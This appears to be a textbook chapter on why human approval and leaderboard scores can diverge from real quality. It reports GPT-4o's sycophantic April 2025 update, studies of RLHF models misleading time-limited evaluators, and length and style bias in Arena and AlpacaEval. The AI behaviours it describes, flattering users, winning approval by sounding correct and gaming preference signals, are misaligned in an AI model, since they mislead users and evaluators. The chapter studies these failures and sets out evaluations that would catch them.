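A fair comparison of SFT and RLHF models gives both the same number of attempts. Kirk and colleagues compared the best of 16 SFT outputs, chosen by a reward model, with a single RLHF output. The SFT model won on summarization but lost on instruction following. Neither result shows which model would do better if both had 16 attempts.

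Who picks the answer also matters, because a user who cannot recognize the best one gains nothing from having it in the set. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models and judge models agreed less with the average rating when the answers were of similar quality. Some of that drop is inevitable because there is less difference to detect, as with ROUGE on good summaries. It still makes these models risky for choosing the best of several good answers, and they may share the preference for familiar text that made the answers less varied.

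## Approval that rises while quality does not: timed evaluators and the GPT-4o update

People who compare single answers miss a loss of variety, and they can also misjudge the answers themselves. Human judges were mostly right when they differed from ROUGE scores on summaries or exact-match scores on factual questions. But in other cases, a model has won more approval without giving better answers, so the human ratings were misleading. The best-known case involved OpenAI's ChatGPT, at a time when 500 million people used it each week.

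### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The model turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of the user, and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and it believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

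A small calculation shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the main signal and three points higher on users' thumbs. The total reward for flattery is then

$$-1 \times w_{\text{main}} + 3 \times w_{\text{thumbs}}$$

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the total is −0.6, so training discourages flattery. A change that moves 0.1 of the weight to the thumbs signal raises the total to −0.2, which still discourages it. Two such changes raise it to 0.2, and training now rewards flattery. (OpenAI has not published its real weights.)

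Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The offline evaluations, which are fixed test sets for things like mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the required checks measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Experienced staff also talk to each new model, and some said this one "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

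OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few people's impressions. It launched the model because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later said this decision was wrong. By Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout finished, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

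In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, it promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

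These accounts are good evidence that users' early reactions were misleading, because OpenAI had reason to prefer a more flattering account of its own review. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published neither the A/B results nor a comparison of versions trained with and without thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The offline evaluations also missed the problem, so the episode does not support automated metrics either.

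### Why a short A/B test can favor flattery

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new version of a product and compares how they respond. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and how much people use the model. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so if the new version gets more thumbs-up ratings, the update probably caused the increase, but users may be approving of answers that are no better.

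Suppose a user asks whether to leave a job and start a business. The old model lists the risks, and the new one calls the plan brilliant. The user enjoys the compliment immediately but will not know for months whether the advice was good, so a rating given right away reflects that enjoyment but few of the consequences.

Testing more users does not solve this. With 100,000 users in each group, each giving one rating, a rise in thumbs-up from 80% to 81% is more than five standard errors from zero. The developer can be almost certain that people liked the new version slightly more without knowing whether it helped them.

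Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose 1% of conversations involve users in distress or about to do something rash, and all of them recognize the new model's answer as harmful and withhold a thumbs-up. If approval in all other conversations rises from 80% to 81%, overall approval still rises to 80.2%. In practice, many of those users would like the answer at the time, so the measured gain would be even larger.

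A short test also measures people's reactions only while the compliments are new. Praise for every question may please someone on the first day and annoy them by the tenth. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Another weakness of the GPT-4o test was that thumbs-up data served as both a training reward and a measure of success. A test that uses the same signal as the training cannot show that the signal is wrong, because a model trained to earn approval will probably earn more of it whether or not it has improved. Similarly, an over-optimized summarizer keeps gaining reward after its summaries have got worse.

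### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

OpenAI had no answer key for its users' conversations, so it could not count how often people approved of a bad answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) could count this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* because they used tasks with known answers.

The first task was reading comprehension. A model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the right answer to each question. The second task was to write a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the available unit tests, on average 34 per problem.

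The researchers fine-tuned two models of about seven billion parameters on example answers, then trained them further with RLHF. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had no such data for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest unit tests. People in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63).

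Evaluators then judged the answers given before and after RLHF to 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written them. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For programming, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes per question and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table gives the results, and its last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

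| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they had not become careless.

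The formula for an automated metric's score also applies to human approval. Before RLHF, the programming model was right about 35% of the time. After RLHF, evaluators accepted 47.9% of its wrong answers, up from 29.6%. If the model's accuracy and the share of right answers that evaluators rejected stayed the same, this rise would add about 12 percentage points to approval. Evaluators accepting more wrong answers could therefore account for most of the apparent improvement.

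Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised a serious challenge to this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that the training pipeline had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not see the passage. Training could therefore hardly have taught the model to answer correctly, and the model could raise its reward only by sounding correct. In the programming task, the pipeline had also truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

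They then repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the information missing from the original experiment, accuracy stayed near chance. They repeated the training in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation.

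Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argued that many companies also have to shorten long inputs, and said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate reviewers who have no time to check a long text. That is a reasonable condition to study, but the original paper did not mention it and presented the training as a standard pipeline.

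The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. It is still useful for understanding human evaluation, because the evaluators had the full passage and yet approved more of a model that was no more accurate. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and note that training on user feedback has already caused such behavior in real products.

### Confident wording and borrowed style

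Evaluators can misjudge answers even without reinforcement learning, because some features of an answer are much easier to notice than its accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of a confident tone. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, using hidden instructions to make some answers assertive and others cautious. Crowdworkers then marked the factual errors. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up, but earned only 60 pence for each pair of answers. The researchers also checked a sample carefully themselves.

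| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that a confident tone makes a model more accurate. The researchers' sample had only about 60 answers in each style, so their order of the three styles is uncertain, and they were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. But a gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to blame on either problem. (The figures leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common.)

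Overall ratings were not much better at reflecting factual errors. In a separate experiment, one group of crowdworkers rated answers from one to five by whatever standard they liked, and another group marked ten kinds of error. A refusal to answer lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, though this could be partly because good answers also sound confident. Training on such ratings could make a model more assertive without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama 2, which sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality rating, but those models also differed in many other ways.

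A model can also pick up a confident style by imitation. In 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim with models of up to 13 billion parameters in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). About 70 crowdworkers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model wrote them, and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

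However, training on a broad set of ChatGPT conversations did not improve the models on any of the benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, programming and factual questions. On Natural Questions, the 13B model's score fell from 20% to 15%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's structure and tone. GPT-4 classified 98% of their answers as authoritative, up from 57% before training, but many of the facts were wrong.

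The benchmarks correctly showed that imitation had not closed the gap with ChatGPT, but some of the five-point fall on Natural Questions may be metric mismatch. Gudibande and colleagues scored that test by exact match, and they suspected a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The main conclusion does not depend on those five points, because the models also failed to improve on a multiple-choice test and on a programming test that runs the code, where a chatty style matters less. ChatGPT, whose style the models had copied, also did far better on Natural Questions under the same exact-match rule.

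The crowdworkers also had a different task. They judged overall quality, and the researchers had removed the coding questions. Their ratings may have fairly reflected how the answers read, but they were a poor guide to how much the models knew. Using a judge model instead would not have helped, since GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

### Immediate liking, considered judgment and outcome

A product exists to satisfy its users, so their preference for a flattering or confident model is some reason to think that model is better for them. This holds for a bedtime story or a birthday poem, where enjoyment is most of what the user wants and nobody else is in a position to overrule their judgment. The reason is much weaker for advice and information, because people usually want a good decision or a true belief.

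The word "preference" covers three things that can differ. Immediate liking is how a person reacts on reading the answer. Considered judgment is what the same person thinks after checking the answer or learning how things turned out. The outcome is what happened, such as whether the program ran or the purchase met the buyer's needs. If people withdraw their approval once they know the outcome, a developer cannot defend the first rating as what users want.

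Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured all three in one experiment. They begin from the observation that a rating given straight after a conversation is partly a prediction. Leaving out some detail, the two kinds of rating correspond to

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\left[U(s)\right] \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[U(s)\right]$$

where $s$ is the state of the world and $U$ is how good it turns out to be for the user. In the first formula, $b$ is what the user believes after the conversation. In the second, $P$ is a forecast that does not depend on what the chatbot said. A chatbot can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ just by changing the user's beliefs, but it can raise $V_{\text{later}}$ only by helping the user choose better.

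Suppose a television has a 30% chance of meeting a buyer's requirement. A suitable one is worth 0.8 to the buyer, and an unsuitable one is worth -1. If a chatbot honestly says it is unsure, the buyer expects to lose 0.46 by buying, and so doesn't buy. If it claims the television is suitable, the buyer expects to gain 0.8. Training on immediate ratings favors the unsupported claim, although buyers who believe it lose 0.46 on average.

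Liang and colleagues used DPO to train two versions of Llama-3-8B as shopping assistants. A larger language model played the customers and supplied the preferences, judging conversations for one version as soon as they ended and for the other only after receiving a simulated result of the purchase. Then 200 people shopped with one assistant or the other. Each had a requirement to meet, such as a particular screen resolution, and could learn about the products only from the assistant. They rated the assistant from one to five after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product.

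| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings differed by only 0.05 points, well within chance, so an A/B test that stopped there would have found the two assistants equally good. After people learned the result, the ratings differed by more than one point. Buying nothing has a usefulness score of 0, and the first assistant's average score was below that, so its users would on average have done better not to shop at all.

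Shoppers had no other source of information, which made this effect unusually likely. The purchases were also not real, and shoppers gave the second rating minutes later, not after weeks of owning a television. The experiment shows that immediate ratings can fail completely to distinguish good advice from bad, but it does not show how often they mislead in ordinary use.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than less sycophantic ones and trusted the model more. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed some of their 3,075 participants for three weeks. Most people who could choose between response styles chose the sycophantic one, because it made them feel understood rather than because they thought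 its advice was better. Over the three weeks, users of sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, a change that ratings of single conversations could not have detected.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared a baseline GPT-5.4-mini with three versions given standing instructions, one to put accuracy before agreement and two to be sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet among 200 people who each discussed policy questions with one of the four, those who got the accuracy-first version were the least satisfied, rating it 3.76 out of 5 compared with 4.41 for the baseline. They also found it less respectful.

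In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written. The accurate version did not lead to better emails. Its users' final drafts scored 0.03 points higher on a five-point scale than those of baseline users (95% interval −0.13 to 0.18), so a large difference either way is unlikely. The emails were short and fairly easy to write, and a language model graded them, so any benefit from better feedback may have been hard to detect.

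These results don't prove that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on one set of tasks and approval on another, and the accurate version may have agreed with users less and also had a less pleasant manner. If so, a developer could make it more considerate without making it less accurate. The two sycophantic versions also scored no higher with users than the baseline, so beyond a certain point, more flattery may reduce accuracy without increasing approval.

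### Evaluations that would catch the problem

The most direct safeguard is to include tasks with known answers in a human evaluation and report how often evaluators accept wrong answers from each version of the model. With about 125 wrong answers from each version, an increase as large as the one in Wen and colleagues' programming task would be three standard errors from zero. Detecting a smaller rise, from 30% to 35%, at two standard errors would require about 700 wrong answers from each version.

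Even when a question has no answer key, developers can give evaluators more time. A developer could give a random half of the evaluators three minutes and the other half as long as they want. If the new model's advantage is smaller in the second group, haste accounts for part of the advantage. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their experiment does not show how much a longer one would have helped. Extra time would do little for evaluators who lack the knowledge to spot a mistake, so developers have reason to use experts on technical subjects.

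The order of the questions also matters. In Hosking and colleagues' data, crowdworkers who first checked an answer for particular errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely. The researchers call this priming, and it could lead evaluators to neglect faults they were not asked to check. But for a model that gives factual advice, it is probably better for evaluators to think about accuracy before they give an overall rating.

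Expert review failed at OpenAI because the experts' concerns were too vague to outweigh favorable metrics. Reviewers need specific questions, such as whether the model agreed with a bad plan, and the developer should decide before the test which findings will delay a launch. OpenAI's promise to block launches based on qualitative evidence partly addresses this, but someone must still decide how much concern is enough to block one.

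Delayed ratings address the problem of A/B tests ending too soon. A developer can keep a random group of users on the old version for several weeks and ask both them and users of the new version whether earlier advice turned out well. OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Delayed ratings can also mislead, because users who had a bad experience may have left and good advice sometimes turns out badly by chance. Where the facts are already known, as in the shopping experiment, evaluators can learn the result before they rate the answer.

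Flattery needs a separate test, and one such test requires no answer key. The tester asks a model for feedback on the same poem, argument or piece of mathematics twice, once neutrally and once after the user says "I really like" it. The work has not changed, so the feedback should not become more positive. When Naveed and Fain ran this test, a judge model rated the baseline's feedback as more positive after the user's remark in 94.7% of the comparisons that were not ties, compared with 65.2% for the version told to prioritize accuracy. A model unaffected by the remark would score about 50%.

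Another test is to challenge a model's correct answer and record whether the model abandons it. The test should also include justified challenges, because otherwise a model could pass by never admitting a mistake. Developers need both tests, since results on one do not predict results on the other. The instruction to be strongly sycophantic cut accuracy under pressure from 59.6% to 8.7%, but it did not make the model's feedback more sensitive to what users said they liked. All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on an ordinary knowledge test without pressure, so a standard benchmark would have shown almost no difference between them. Because each of OpenAI's changes had looked harmless alone, developers need to run these tests on the combined model that users will get.

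## Length and style in public preference rankings

People who compare two answers may favor the longer or more neatly formatted one even if it is no better, just as they may favor a flattering one. Public rankings of chat models are based on such comparisons, and developers quote a model's position when they release it. The best-known ranking began in 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley, as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena.

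### From votes to scores

Anyone can type a request on Arena's website and get answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for one answer or declares a tie, and then learns which models wrote them. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies the usual loss for reward models. Each model $i$ has a strength $\beta_i$, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

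Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each language model's strength, choosing the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A plain win rate would overstate the quality of a language model that had mostly faced weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this, and it can also compare language models that have never faced each other. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, each difference in strength is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405. The two add up to 0.81, so A should beat C about 69% of the time.

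Arena's published scores use the rating scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 70-point lead corresponds to a 60% win rate, and a 17-point lead to only 52%. Neighboring models are often that close, so Arena now gives a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own.

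### Adding length and formatting

These scores combine every reason a user might have for a vote. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the ranking, tried to separate style from the rest by adding terms to the model:

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \beta_i - \beta_j + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

Each $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in length or in the number of headings, lists or bold passages. For length, it is a rescaled version of $(\ell_i - \ell_j)/(\ell_i + \ell_j)$. Because of the division by total length, a gap between 20 and 40 tokens counts as large, and a gap between 500 and 520 counts as small. The adjustment is similar to the one OpenAI used for summaries.

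Suppose one model beats another 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.405, and the length term accounts for 0.25 of that. Removing the length term leaves 0.155, which corresponds to a win rate of about 54%, and reduces the model's rating lead from 70 points to 27.

In LMSYS's data, length had a coefficient of 0.249, far above those for lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If one unit is a standard deviation, an answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation would win 56% of comparisons between two equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for the longer answers that contain them. The table shows how the adjustments changed some models' ranks.

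| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Adjusting for length and style changed the order of four models that had been up to ten places apart in the Arena ranking. Two small models fell below Claude 3 Opus, a much larger model that many users had thought was ranked too low.

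Style adjustment has since become routine. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the ranking of models with web search would return to plain Bradley-Terry scores because style had different effects there, which implies that adjusted scores were the default elsewhere. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. It found that users in these comparisons also favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns, and it added a term for each bias.

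Users outside Arena also prefer longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking based on comparisons within its users' ordinary chats. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won only 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth place to tenth.

### Length in the gains from RLHF

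If people and reward models prefer long answers, preference training should make answers longer, and part of its measured benefit may come from length alone. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Long Way to Go*, using LLaMA 7B and three preference datasets: human judgments of answers to web questions, technical answers ranked by upvotes, and machine-generated preferences between chat replies.

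To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, one study grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and measured the gain within each group. It also replaced the reward model with a rule based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers at a fixed target length.

| Data | Average tokens, SFT → RLHF | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate over SFT, reward model | Win rate over SFT, length rule |
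|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical answers | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Chat replies | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On web questions, only 2% of the gain in reward remained among answers of similar length. This figure is uncertain because the SFT and RLHF answers barely overlapped in length, but a run with a stronger KL penalty still gave only 15%. When the researchers balanced the web data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing, which shows that it had learned little besides a preference for length.

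The win rates are harder to interpret. On web questions, the length rule produced answers of 118 tokens, about half as long as those from ordinary RLHF, yet they won nearly as often. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but a win rate of just 48%. The length rule must therefore have changed more than length, and Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty pushed the model towards more descriptive answers instead of repetition. The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and may have had their own bias towards length. Although the experiment is strong evidence about what these reward models had learned, it is weak evidence about what people wanted.

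Extra words can raise a model's win rate while lowering its F1 score, even if its knowledge is unchanged. This suggests how win rates and benchmark scores can diverge.

### A judge model's taste for length

AlpacaEval, then a popular benchmark, had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from a baseline, which was also GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer could easily exploit the benchmark by prompting a model for more detail. Telling the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%.

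The correction for length used a logistic model with terms for the two models, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero, as in OpenAI's adjustment for summaries, gave win rates of 51.6% for the detailed version and 41.9% for the concise one. Part of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a less detailed answer can leave out something the user needs.

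Adjusting for length lowered the rankings of open models trained with RLHF the most. Dubois and colleagues note that this would be consistent with developers having tuned their models to the benchmark. The win rate of a Mistral model that the company Snorkel had trained with DPO fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while that of an older GPT-4, whose answers were about half as long, rose from 23.6% to 38.1%.

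Adjusting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for an improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). Arena did not yet adjust its own scores for style, so the change brought the judge's verdicts closer to people's unadjusted votes. The judge therefore probably favored longer responses more than people did. With 38 models, a correlation of 0.98 still corresponds to a typical difference of about two places per model between the two rankings.

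Corrections for length can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for good answers that were about as long as the baseline's. A naive adjustment attributed the poor results of the truncated answers to their length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length term reduced the adjusted win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

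The models in both studies are now outdated, but the problem the studies describe remains. In July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models trained on millions of Arena votes. The announcement mentions no adjustment for length. A reward model that predicts votes well will also predict the votes decided by length, so it needs the same correction as the votes themselves. Arena's ranking of agents, launched a month earlier, relies less on taste. It uses signals from each session, such as whether the user downloaded the resulting file or had to try again.

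### Whether the adjustment removes bias or quality

All these corrections remove the effect of length. That is right if evaluators merely like long answers, but if longer answers are better because they contain more, the correction removes credit for real quality.

Votes alone cannot show which is the case. Suppose the log-odds of a vote are $\delta c + \lambda z$, where $c$ is the difference in useful content and $z$ the difference in length. Longer answers usually contain more, so let $c = kz$ plus a part unrelated to length. A fitted model that includes length but not content will then find a coefficient of about

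$$\gamma = \lambda + \delta k$$

In the earlier example, length contributed 0.25 to the log-odds. If all of that reflects a taste for longer answers, the right adjusted win rate is 54%. If only 0.05 reflects taste and the other 0.20 reflects the content of longer answers, the right rate is 59%. Both cases produce the same votes, so collecting more votes would not show which is correct.

LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational, noting that a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Scale AI's ranking has the same problem with waiting time. Its users preferred answers that took longer to load, so Scale AI adjusts for loading time as well. This adjustment alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. If reasoning both delayed and improved the answers, the adjustment removed some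 of that improvement from the model's score.

Tone is also hard to separate from substance. When Arena added terms for emojis and sentiment, it found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to make fun of them, which called for a harsh tone.

An experiment can separate the effect of length from the effect of content by varying the two independently. Researchers could take an answer that makes three useful points and write a short and a long version with those three points, and a short and a long version with five. Someone else would check that the padding in the long versions adds no information. Each evaluator would compare one randomly chosen version with the same rival answer. The table gives invented win rates for two kinds of evaluator.

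| Version | Evaluators who like length | Evaluators who want content |
|---|---|---|
| Short, three points | 50% | 50% |
| Long, three points | 56% | 50% |
| Short, five points | 50% | 56% |
| Long, five points | 56% | 56% |

Real evaluators would probably fall between the two. Clumsy padding could also annoy them and hide a preference for length, so the long versions would have to read naturally. Dubois and colleagues' verbosity test does not settle the question, because a model told to give more detail changes both the length and the content of its answers. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

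Without such a trial, it is sensible to look at the scores both with and without the length adjustment. A preference-trained model that beats its SFT version on both has improved in more than length. If it wins only without the adjustment, someone has to read the answers and check whether the extra text is useful.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1417, second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version Meta released. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer Simon Willison at first thought the rank was the released model's, then added a correction.

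The version of Llama 4 Maverick that LMArena first ranked was called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had customized it to optimize for human preference and should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and added the released model to the ranking. The Decoder (2025) reported that the released model ranked 32nd by April 12, although it had done well on standard tests.

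Despite its title, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customized versions and that the name of Meta's version included "Experimental". However, Meta had not made clear that people who downloaded Maverick would get a different version.

Style explained at least part of the difference. When Arena adjusted its scores for formatting, emojis and tone, the experimental version dropped in rank. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation, describes this version answering a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis but no direct answer. The company also disagreed with 52% of 500 Arena votes it examined. That figure is hard to believe as voters' error rate, because if every vote were a choice between two answers, voting at random would have produced about 50% disagreement.

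The fall from second to 32nd overstates the gap in quality because scores in the ranking often differ only marginally, as The Decoder also notes. The fall shows that tuning for preference can move one model family by 30 places, but not that the experimental version was worse at anything. Determining how much of the difference was real improvement would require comparing the two versions on tasks with known answers.

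Arena has since changed its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make it public within two weeks. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. These rules address the confusion over versions, but a developer can still tune the public model for votes.

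### Private variants and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

A developer can also gain rank by testing many versions and publishing the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, so they had inside experience and an interest in the outcome.

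In a test of the effect, two copies of the same model submitted under different names scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The identical copies differed only by chance. Their confidence intervals were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of roughly ten. The best of $N$ equally good models will on average score above their true level by

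$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(e_1, \ldots, e_N)\right] \approx s\,c_N$$

where $s$ is the standard error and $c_N$ is about 1.5 for ten models and 2.0 for 27. So luck alone would add about 20 points to the best of 27, equivalent to a 53% win rate against an equal. Singh and colleagues' own simulation gave larger gains, though the paper describes it inconsistently, once as about 100 points from ten variants and once as about 50 points from 20. The simulated variants also differed in true strength, which probably explains most of the extra gain.

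Choosing the variant that people like best is a legitimate use of a test. LMArena defends the practice on those grounds, calling it positive when testing before release helps developers optimize for people's preferences. But if voters favor length and cheerful formatting, choosing among 27 variants will also select for those traits, which weakens this defense.

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data from the ranking and OpenAI 20.4%. To measure the effect of this data, they fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, replacing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mixture with Arena data. A judge model then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts.

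| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers interpret this as overfitting to the ranking. The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge declined slightly, but that would also be expected if the model had become better at answering chat requests, which MMLU does not test. A judge model decided the win rates, so style may have contributed too. Experts could distinguish these explanations by grading answers to requests from outside Arena.

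The paper also criticizes the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the task stays the same. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. During the study period, 205 models almost stopped appearing in comparisons, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A language model that was good at Russian but left early would keep a score based mostly on English prompts.

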